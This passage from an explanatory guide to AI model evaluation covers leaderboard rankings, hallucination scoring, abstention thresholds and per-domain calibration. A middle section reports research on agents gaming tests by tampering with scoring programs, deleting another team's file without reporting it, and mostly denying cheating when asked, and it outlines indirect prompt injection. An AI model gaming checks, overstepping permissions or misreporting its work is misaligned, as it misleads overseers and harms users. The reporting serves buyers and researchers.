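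The obvious ways to handle a missing score have problems. If the publisher dropped contracts for every candidate, the legal department would lose the one category it needs. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) objects that counting a missing score as last place penalises a candidate regardless of its real performance.

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, propose a compromise. If B beats A on contracts and C is untested, their method gives equal weight to C finishing first, second or third and averages the Borda points. C therefore gets one point for contracts, B gets 1.67 and A gets 0.33. Over all three categories, C has 4 points, B has 2.67 and A has 2.33. With C's real contract score, all three would have tied on 3. The method assumes that an untested model would perform about average, which is reasonable if the test was too expensive to run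 but too generous if the developer hid a poor result.

A buyer can instead calculate how high the missing score would have to be. With the costs above, Model C would need to get about 80% of contracts right to be cheaper than Model B. The department can test C on a sample of its own contracts and will probably find out quickly that C falls short of 80%.

### One ranking or several

A company with one workload needs only one ranking, but a public leaderboard serves people who want different things. Several researchers argue that a public leaderboard should publish more than one ranking, or at least a top group of models that suits more of its users.

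*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. 60% of users rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. A Bradley–Terry rating, the kind Arena calculates from votes, puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top, which are the three models the minority likes least. The paper also constructs a second population that would produce the same votes on every pair of models, but in which everyone's favourite is in the top three. So you can't tell from the pairwise totals alone whether a leaderboard is failing a large minority.

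They propose a standard called local stability. A top-*k* list meets it if no model outside the list is preferred to everything on it by more than 1/*k* of users. The top three in the example fail because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of them, and the limit is a third. In a simulation based on Arena's prompt categories, the Bradley–Terry top five failed when users within a category had fairly similar tastes, and the top four failed when those tastes were closest. The researchers' own rankings passed at every length. However, the users were simulated, and Arena couldn't apply the new method to the votes it already has, because the method requires control over which models each person compares across several votes.

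Moondra and colleagues fitted 389 rankings to real Arena votes, one to all the votes and the others to groups defined by language, language family, task or a combination of these. They then looked for a small "portfolio" of rankings that would fit most votes. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability, apparently at least 65% in the headline result. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

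The comparison is much less impressive than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it in hindsight. Any ranking with wide gaps between the models, paired with its exact reverse, would cover 100% of votes without describing anyone's taste, because one of the two would confidently predict whichever model won. The five selected rankings came from small slices such as Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts and Arabic coding prompts, and none came from English, so they seem unlikely to represent the five main kinds of Arena user. The study also scored the rankings on the same votes it had used to fit them.

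The paper's evidence that language matters more than task has a similar weakness. Ratings were much more spread out within languages than within tasks, which the researchers interpret as stronger agreement among voters. But small groups produce a wide spread by chance, and the researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes for 52 models, or about two contests per model. A model that wins or loses both gets an extreme rating, even if voters choose at random. The ten task groups share about 89,000 decisive votes, so their ratings are far less noisy.

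Moondra and colleagues compared the language groups with random groups of votes, and the random groups had smaller spreads. This would be good evidence if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. Language probably affects which model people prefer, but the study doesn't establish how much, or that it matters more than the task.

The paper also gives a 50-point lead a 53% chance of winning, when the standard formula, which it includes, gives 57%. The lower figure comes from an appendix that uses *e* in place of 10. The paper concludes that the top 50 models on Arena's website were practically indistinguishable. In the study's own ranking, however, first and 50th place are 268 points apart, which gives the top model an 82% chance of beating the 50th by the standard formula and 66% by the appendix's.

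The other is the share of decisive votes that cancel out, which is "nearly two-thirds" in the abstract but 72% in the main text. Neither figure proves that voters fall into opposing camps. If all voters had the same tastes and the better model in each pair won 64% of the time, the 36 losses in every 100 votes would cancel 36 wins, so 72% of the votes would cancel out.

The most fine-grained approach would give each user a personal ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated one for each of 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes in Arena data from 2023, which covered 20 models. The average correlation between the personal and global rankings was 0.43 using Elo ratings and only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry ratings. The paper concludes that the global ranking is misleading for most users.

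The two methods give very different results on the same votes, which suggests a problem with the data. These users submitted 59 different prompts on average, so each model had about six contests per person. A win rate from six contests has a standard error of about 20 points. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points and every user had identical tastes, one user's win rates would correlate with the true ones at only about 0.6, or about 0.4 for a user with 25 votes. Much of the apparent disagreement under Elo could therefore be noise. The Bradley–Terry method can be even less stable with so few votes, because a model that wins all its contests has no finite best-fitting strength.

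Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings from that user's topics and writing style. On 18 users left out of the training, the average error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than when they predicted the same ratings for everyone. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real, but the gains are probably overstated because the researchers chose the predictor's design based on its results for those same 18 users.

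A company can test whether a team needs its own ranking by splitting the team's votes randomly in half, fitting a ranking to the first half, and checking whether that ranking predicts the second half better than the company-wide ranking does. If it doesn't, the team should use the company-wide ranking until it has more votes.

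## Does the most accurate model make the fewest harmful errors?

The most accurate model doesn't necessarily make the fewest harmful errors, because saying "I don't know" lowers accuracy as much as giving a wrong answer. Suppose a lawyer asks how much notice a company must give to end a supplier contract under Portuguese law. One model says it doesn't know, and the lawyer spends ten minutes looking it up. Another model makes up a period of 30 days, and the company misses the real deadline.

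The expected-cost formula has the same weakness if the buyer calculates the error rate as 100% minus accuracy. To fix this, the buyer needs to know how often each model answers wrongly and how often it declines to answer.

### How AA-Omniscience separates the outcomes

Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to make this distinction. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. (The version in the current Intelligence Index has 3,000.)

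An AI agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources and revised or threw out ambiguous ones. The developers tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard. Each has one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. One law question asks for the 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage in contract law.

Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting they don't know is better than answering incorrectly. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with a reference answer and gives one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it isn't certain, the question is graded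 as not attempted.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three published measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

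### How the penalty changes the ranking

Those first results are now history, but they show clearly how the choice of penalty affects a ranking. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had 16% and 26%. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate,

which gives 0.61 × 0.81, or 49.4%, for GPT-5 and 0.84 × 0.26, or 21.8%, for Haiku. GPT-5 therefore gave more than twice as many right answers, but also more than twice as many wrong ones.

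Whether GPT-5 or Haiku is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer earn one point, a wrong one lose *L* points, and anything else count as zero. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 scores 39 − 49.4*L* and Haiku scores 16 − 21.8*L*. The scores are equal when *L* is 23/27.6, or about 0.83. Haiku ranks higher when *L* is above that, as in the Omniscience Index, where *L* is 1. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's hallucination rate as both 26% and 28%. This calculation uses 26%, and using 28% would only raise the break-even value of *L* to 0.89.

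The table adds two models from the same results, xAI's Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus. Small rounding errors remain. For example, the published index for Opus is 4.8.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score, *L* = 0.5 | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 22.0% | 19.5 | 0.0 | −78.1 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39.0% | 49.4% | 11.6% | 14.3 | −10.4 | −109.2 |
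| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36.0% | 30.7% | 33.3% | **20.6** | **5.3** | −56.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.0% | 21.8% | 62.2% | 5.1 | −5.8 | −49.5 |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Grok 4 is the best choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.36. Opus is best from there until the penalty slightly exceeds the credit for a right answer. Beyond that point, a buyer would do better to use none of these models for questions this hard. Haiku beats GPT-5 at penalties above 0.83, but both have negative scores there. It overtakes Opus only at a penalty of about 2.25, where never answering is better than using either model. So a buyer who looked only at the ranking could pick the least bad model without noticing that it did more harm than good.

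Haiku's answers weren't more trustworthy either. Not counting partial answers, 42% of its answers were right, compared with 44% for GPT-5, 50% for Grok 4 and 54% for Opus. Haiku made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it answered less often.

### When is an answer worth giving?

The same scoring shows when a model should answer at all. If its chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* points on average, and declining earns nothing. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

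*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess, so tests that report only accuracy reward guessing. With a penalty of 1, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

This rule also explains the tipping point between GPT-5 and Haiku. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 51 more answers that were either right or wrong, with a net gain of 23 right answers, or 45% of the 51. The threshold is also 45% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.83, so the extra answers were worth having only if the penalty was lower.

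Suppose that in the legal department, a right answer saves a lawyer $50 of research, and a wrong one leaves the company $500 worse off than if the lawyer had done the research. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 10 times the gain from a right one, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 91%. Following this rule requires a well-calibrated estimate of that chance.

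The AA-Omniscience instructions tell models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, which is true for any penalty above zero, but they don't mention a penalty. A model maximises its index by answering whenever it has at least a 50% chance of being right. A model with the same knowledge that answers only when it has at least a 90% chance scores lower. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how cautiously they interpret the instructions. A deployer whose instructions call for more or less caution could get different rates.

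The right penalty also varies between domains. A wrong drug dose usually does more harm than a wrong date in a company history, so a hospital and a publisher could rank the same models differently. The expected-cost formula can account for this if the buyer enters separate penalties for wrong answers and declined questions in each category.

### Why a low hallucination rate proves little

Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience*, shows how much the best scores improved after 2025. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44 in a version of the list that predates GPT-6.2, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. But MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It has about one billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), and models of that size can store far fewer facts than the leading ones.

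This happens because the formula for the hallucination rate doesn't include correct answers. A model that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. MiniCPM5-1B's 1% means it answered at most one question in 100 wrongly, and declined or only partly answered nearly everything else it didn't get right. This behaviour is useful, but it doesn't make the model a good source of facts.

Conversely, a high hallucination rate can make a model look more error-prone than it is. Fable 5.1 had an index of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. Dividing 24 by the 33 questions in 100 that it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 73%, compared with Haiku's 26% in 2025. Yet Fable 5.1 gave about as many wrong answers per 100 questions as Haiku (24 against 22) and four times as many right ones. The comparison is rough because the questions may have changed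 between the two tests.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model gets better. Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declines, is 30/60, or 50%. If it then correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 30/40, or 75%.

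This also affects the Intelligence Index, where a model that never answered would get 5 of the 15 points available for AA-Omniscience. GPT-5 would have got 4.9 with its 2025 results.

A buyer should therefore look at the shares of right and wrong answers together. If a publisher gives only accuracy and the hallucination rate, the buyer can calculate the share of wrong answers with the formula above. If it gives only the index, the buyer can't tell a model that is right on 40% of questions and wrong on 35% from one that is right on 5% and never wrong.

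### Does the most reliable model change with the domain?

In November 2025, models from three laboratories led the six domains on the Omniscience Index. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The cheaper Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

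These are crossovers. Unlike the hallucination rate, the index always divides by the full number of questions, so it can't produce Simpson's paradox.

The live page also compares models by domain, and by programming language within software engineering. The chart colours range from green for the highest score in a domain to red for the lowest. They show how a model ranks against other models, not how often it is wrong, so the top model is green even in a domain where every model does badly.

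General capability was a poor predictor of Omniscience Index scores. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index of the time but badly on the Omniscience Index because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, showed the opposite pattern. Among models with published sizes, larger ones had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates.

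The benchmark's results may not apply to a particular buyer's work. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model answers questions about Portuguese notice periods. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and their wording may favour related models. The developers also selected questions that were hard for the models of 2025, so a model that answered 31% of them wrong won't necessarily get 31 out of 100 everyday questions wrong.

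The ban on tools also matters because a company would normally let a model search the web or the company's own files. A model that detects a gap in its knowledge can then look up the answer instead of leaving it to a lawyer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku, which have less factual knowledge but guess less often, may suit such systems. In contract review, the answer is usually in the document, so recall matters less than careful reading.

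Sample size is another limit, especially for anyone who uses the free version. Artificial Analysis released 600 of the 6,000 questions and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them. If *c* and *i* now stand for the shares of right and wrong answers, the standard error of the index on *n* questions is

100 × √((*c* + *i* − (*c* − *i*)²)/*n*).

For a model like Claude 4.1 Opus, the standard error is about 1 point on all 6,000 questions. The public set averages 100 questions per domain and 14 per topic, which raises the standard error to about 8 points for a domain and 22 for a topic. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise against using the public set to make claims about domains or topics.

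### Success by cheating

Accuracy scores count some harmful errors as successes. An AI agent can cheat, which is also called reward hacking, by passing a task's check without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

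The safety company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for ordinary tasks in December 2026. For each of 20 models, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The deletion freed the space, so the agent would have passed a simple check of the result.

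| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The most capable model isn't always the best behaved. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by almost four points on the Vals Index in November, but its cheating rate is about five times as high. The exact ratio is uncertain because Opus 5.5, which has the same rate as Fable 5.2, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between these models and Grok 4.7.

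Each of these rates is an equal-weight average across scenarios, so agents that behave very differently can have the same rate. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, and so would one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first would be safe for most companies but disastrous for one whose work resembled the bad scenario. The scenarios span 11 test environments, and according to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes the results for each one. A buyer should start with the environment closest to its own work.

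The ranking also changes with the type of misconduct. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. This chance was lowest for Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), although Gemini 4 models had cheating rates of 8.0% to 19.5%. It was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company whose agents read emails from strangers might therefore choose a different model from one whose agents work only on internal files.

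Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It calls its figures lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

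Cheating rates also depend a lot on the setting, especially when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A company that plans to use a team of agents should therefore test them as a team, because an agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat more once another agent does.

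## Is a model's stated confidence equally reliable in every domain?

A model's stated confidence is usually not equally reliable in every domain. When a model states 90% confidence, it might be right 97% of the time about code but only 83% of the time about contracts. A check that pools all domains can miss this difference completely. The difference matters because the threshold for when a model should answer, and many rules for choosing which outputs people review, depend on a trustworthy estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

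Buyers will mostly have to measure calibration in each domain themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer of *n* tokens:

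P(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Long answers get low products even when each token is highly probable, so researchers often take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens, which gives 0.88 here. Both figures measure confidence in the answer's wording rather than in the fact it states. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on a 30-day notice period but split it between "30 days" and "thirty days".

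A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, including those on the many commercial services that hide token probabilities. A user can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Eight matching answers would mean 80% confidence. But this costs ten times as much, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

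These methods can give very different results. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-4B got only 16% of questions right on MMLU-Pro. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 50 points for token probabilities and 78 points for stated percentages. The 78-point gap fits an average stated confidence of about 94%. A company should therefore test the confidence measure it will use.

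### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 95% confidence on 600 of them and gets 540 right (90%). It states 60% confidence on the other 400 and gets 260 right (65%). A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The model is overconfident on the first group, which falls below the diagonal, and underconfident on the second, which falls above it.

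Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. In the example, both bins are off by 5 points, so the ECE is 5 points. The result can change with the choice of bins.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* in each answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

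Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)².

Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence level, the score splits into these parts:

Brier = Σ (*n*/*N*)(confidence − accuracy)² − Σ (*n*/*N*)(accuracy − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the accuracy over all the answers. The first sum is the calibration part, which researchers often call "reliability". The second is resolution, which is large when high-confidence answers are right much more often than low-confidence ones. The last term depends only on overall accuracy. In the example, the score is 0.0025 − 0.015 + 0.16, or 0.1475.

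### When errors cancel

Now suppose the company's model answers 1,000 coding questions and 1,000 contract questions, and states 90% confidence every time.

| | Answers | Right | Wrong | Gap from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,000 | 970 (97%) | 30 | +7 points |
| Contracts | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 170 | −7 points |
| **Total** | 2,000 | **1,800 (90%)** | **200** | **0** |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero overall and 7 points in each domain. Finer bins wouldn't reveal the errors within domains, because every answer has the same stated confidence.

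If the company accepts every answer with a stated confidence of 90%, it gets the 10% error rate it expected, but 170 of the 200 errors are in contracts. At the earlier costs of $20 per coding error and $500 per contract error, it would lose $85,600, not the $52,000 it would expect from 100 errors of each kind. If nine tenths of the accepted answers concerned contracts, 15.6% would be wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

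The model in this example is also weak at discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Recalibration can't fix this. If the model stated 83% on every contract answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a lawyer find the 170 mistakes.

Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, it doesn't change if they are all inflated in the same way.

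An overall AUROC can also mislead. If the company changes the model's confidence to 97% for every code answer and 83% for every contract answer, AUROC over all 2,000 answers rises from 0.5 to 0.69 but stays at 0.5 within each domain. The lawyers already knew that contracts are harder than code, and they can't use the new figures to tell which contract answers are wrong.

One of the more reassuring studies, *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), tested five models on three question sets of increasing specialisation. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but a rank-based measure of confidence stayed stable. The models' confidence could still help separate correct answers from incorrect ones in specialised domains, but this doesn't show that answers given with 90% confidence were correct equally often in each domain.

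### How much calibration varies

According to *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini was about equally well calibrated in most MMLU-Pro subjects but notably worse in law and engineering. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) shows how combining domains can hide such differences. One model's calibration error was only 0.02 over five domains combined, but 250% higher in virology.

A model can also be overconfident in one domain and underconfident in another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions in four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident about questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident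 in all four categories.

The paper concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 was better calibrated than the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But both had a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimals. The Brier score also depends on resolution and accuracy, so it doesn't show which model was better calibrated.

These studies use categories chosen in advance, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for unreliable regions without category labels. They calculated the error for each answer by subtracting the model's confidence from the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then trained a program to place questions with similar errors near each other on a map, and averaged the errors of neighbouring questions. They classed regions with an average below −5 points as overconfident and those above +5 points as underconfident, then checked these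 regions on separate test questions.

They did this for 12 models on four datasets, or 48 combinations. In 18 of them, calibration error in the worse region was at least 6 points higher than in the data as a whole, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. The other 30 combinations had smaller gaps. A dataset's standard divisions didn't always reveal these regions. For example, one dataset of human preferences was split into "helpful" and "harmless" parts, but neither part showed the full pattern for Qwen3-8B. All the models were base models, without the later training that turns them into assistants. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this training tends to make calibration worse.

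Large domain differences in other scores are weaker evidence. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 1,080 questions. About a fifth were made up, and the correct response to those was to abstain. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.72 in commonsense and 0.25 in medicine, but the score combines right answers and correct abstentions, so it doesn't measure calibration.

The medical questions may also have been faulty. The published scores imply that the model got credit for 54 of 216 medical questions. If it abstained on the made-up ones as often as it did in other domains, about 40 of those credits came from abstaining. That leaves about 14 right answers to 173 real questions, or 8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A sample medical question asks for the exception among "all the following" conditions but doesn't list any, while the sample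 commonsense question lists all its options.

Meng and colleagues report each model's calibration only for all domains combined. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 50% of the questions it answered, with an expected calibration error of 48 points, so it apparently stated about 98% confidence on average. A lawyer should ignore such a confidence figure in any domain.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of 100 simulated probability estimates and asked them to choose a phrase such as "very likely" or "unlikely" to describe the risk. They presented the lists with six different stories, about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the aurora. The story affected most models' choices, though not in any consistent direction. GPT-5.4 was a counterexample, as it was largely unaffected by the story and scored 0.96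 out of 1.

In this study, "calibration" means that a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities. GPT-5.4 was describing numbers it had been given, which is easier than judging whether its own answer about a contract is right. It did much worse at describing how uncertain the estimates were, scoring 0.37, or 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. Yet it chose the same phrase in all ten repetitions of each task, so repeated answers can agree and still be wrong.

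### Recalibrating each domain

The simplest remedy is to correct the confidence figures separately in each domain. The company collects the model's answers from a domain, has people grade them right or wrong, and compares accuracy with stated confidence. If the model is right on 83% of the contract answers for which it states 90% confidence, the company replaces 90% with 83%. It then checks the correction on a separate set of graded answers.

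With few marked answers, correcting each level of confidence separately is unreliable. Platt scaling instead fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, for the whole domain:

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*,

where *p* is the original confidence and *q* the corrected one. If *a* is 1, a *b* of −0.61 turns 90% into 83% for contracts, and a *b* of 1.28 turns 90% into 97% for code.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this in three areas of biology. Models read up to 16 experimental results and gave the probability that a related hypothesis was true. There were 2,000 test cases in each area, and half the hypotheses were true. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on half the cases in an area and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, before and after:

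| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on cancer cells | 0.332 → 0.016 | 0.338 → 0.223 | 0.686 → 0.685 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.307 → 0.025 | 0.292 → 0.179 | 0.805 → 0.804 |
| Genetic links to human traits | 0.079 → 0.053 | 0.202 → 0.197 | 0.765 → 0.765 |

Stating 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. Before the correction, Opus beat that only on genetic links, so a laboratory might have concluded that its forecasts were useless in the other two domains. After the correction, it beat 0.25 in all three and did best on the genes that cancer cells need. The high AUROC shows that Opus already ranked those hypotheses well, but its probabilities were much too low.

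The test's design may partly explain this. A model may reasonably expect most proposed effects to be false, but exactly half of those in the test were true. Telling the models to start from a 50% chance that an effect was true modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

### Groups that overlap

Separate corrections don't work so neatly when a task belongs to several groups. Should a Korean contract get the correction for contracts or the one for Korean text? Multicalibration requires the confidence figures to be right in both. For every group and every level of confidence *v*,

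P(right, given confidence *v* and membership of the group) ≈ *v*.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a standard procedure. For each combination of group and confidence level, it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, then multiplies the result by that combination's share of all answers. It corrects the confidence for the combination with the largest result and repeats these steps until each group's error is within a set tolerance.

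In the invented example below, a model states 90% confidence in each of its 1,000 answers. The company wants correct figures for two groups, contracts and Korean text.

| | Answers | Right | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English contracts | 400 | 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Korean contracts | 100 | 55% | 90% | 70% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Other Korean texts | 100 | 85% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 85% | 85% |
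| Code | 400 | 98% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At the start, Korean text has the largest error, 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008, compared with about 0.006 for contracts. Korean answers are 70% accurate, so step 1 changes the stated confidence of all 200 to 70%. The largest remaining error is then in contracts marked 70%, which are all Korean and only 55% right. Steps 3 and 4 correct the other Korean texts and the English contracts. Code keeps its wrong confidence figure because it belongs to neither group.

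With two groups, the company could have corrected each row of the table separately. But ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations, most of which have hardly any data. Multicalibration needs enough answers for each group at each level of confidence, but not for each combination of groups.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on answers from Qwen3-8B. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the token probabilities of "True" and "False". They grouped the questions by meaning, which gave 39 topics for MMLU. Ordinary calibration ignored the topics and replaced each confidence score with the accuracy of answers with that score. The table shows the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst topic, calculated as the square root of the published squared error.

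| | Model's accuracy | Uncorrected | Ordinary calibration | Calibration by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 62 points | 25 points | 18 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 73 points | 36 points | 26 points |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 57 points | 29 points | 21 points |
| PopQA | 21% | 86 points | 66 points | 30 points |

Chance inflates these figures, because each comes from the worst of dozens of topics and the smallest topics may have only about 40 test answers. On MMLU, the margin of error before calibration by topic overlaps with the margin after it. The improvement on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, is far too large to be due to chance.

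Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a topic. After calibration by topic, MMLU computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence had an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But when the model's written reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest. There were only 87 such answers, and the researchers chose them as an illustration. More convincingly, adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the Brier score on all four benchmarks, by 4.5% to 15%.

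Grouping answers by their reasoning alone also made confidence more accurate within topics. Some apparent differences between domains may therefore arise because the model's reasoning shows hesitation more often in some domains, and its stated confidence doesn't fully reflect this.

On MMLU, ordinary calibration gave a Brier score of 0.137, barely better than the score of about 0.139 from stating 83% confidence for every answer. The calibrated confidence levels matched overall accuracy reasonably well but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Calibration using both topic and reasoning groups improved the score to 0.112.

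### When the work changes

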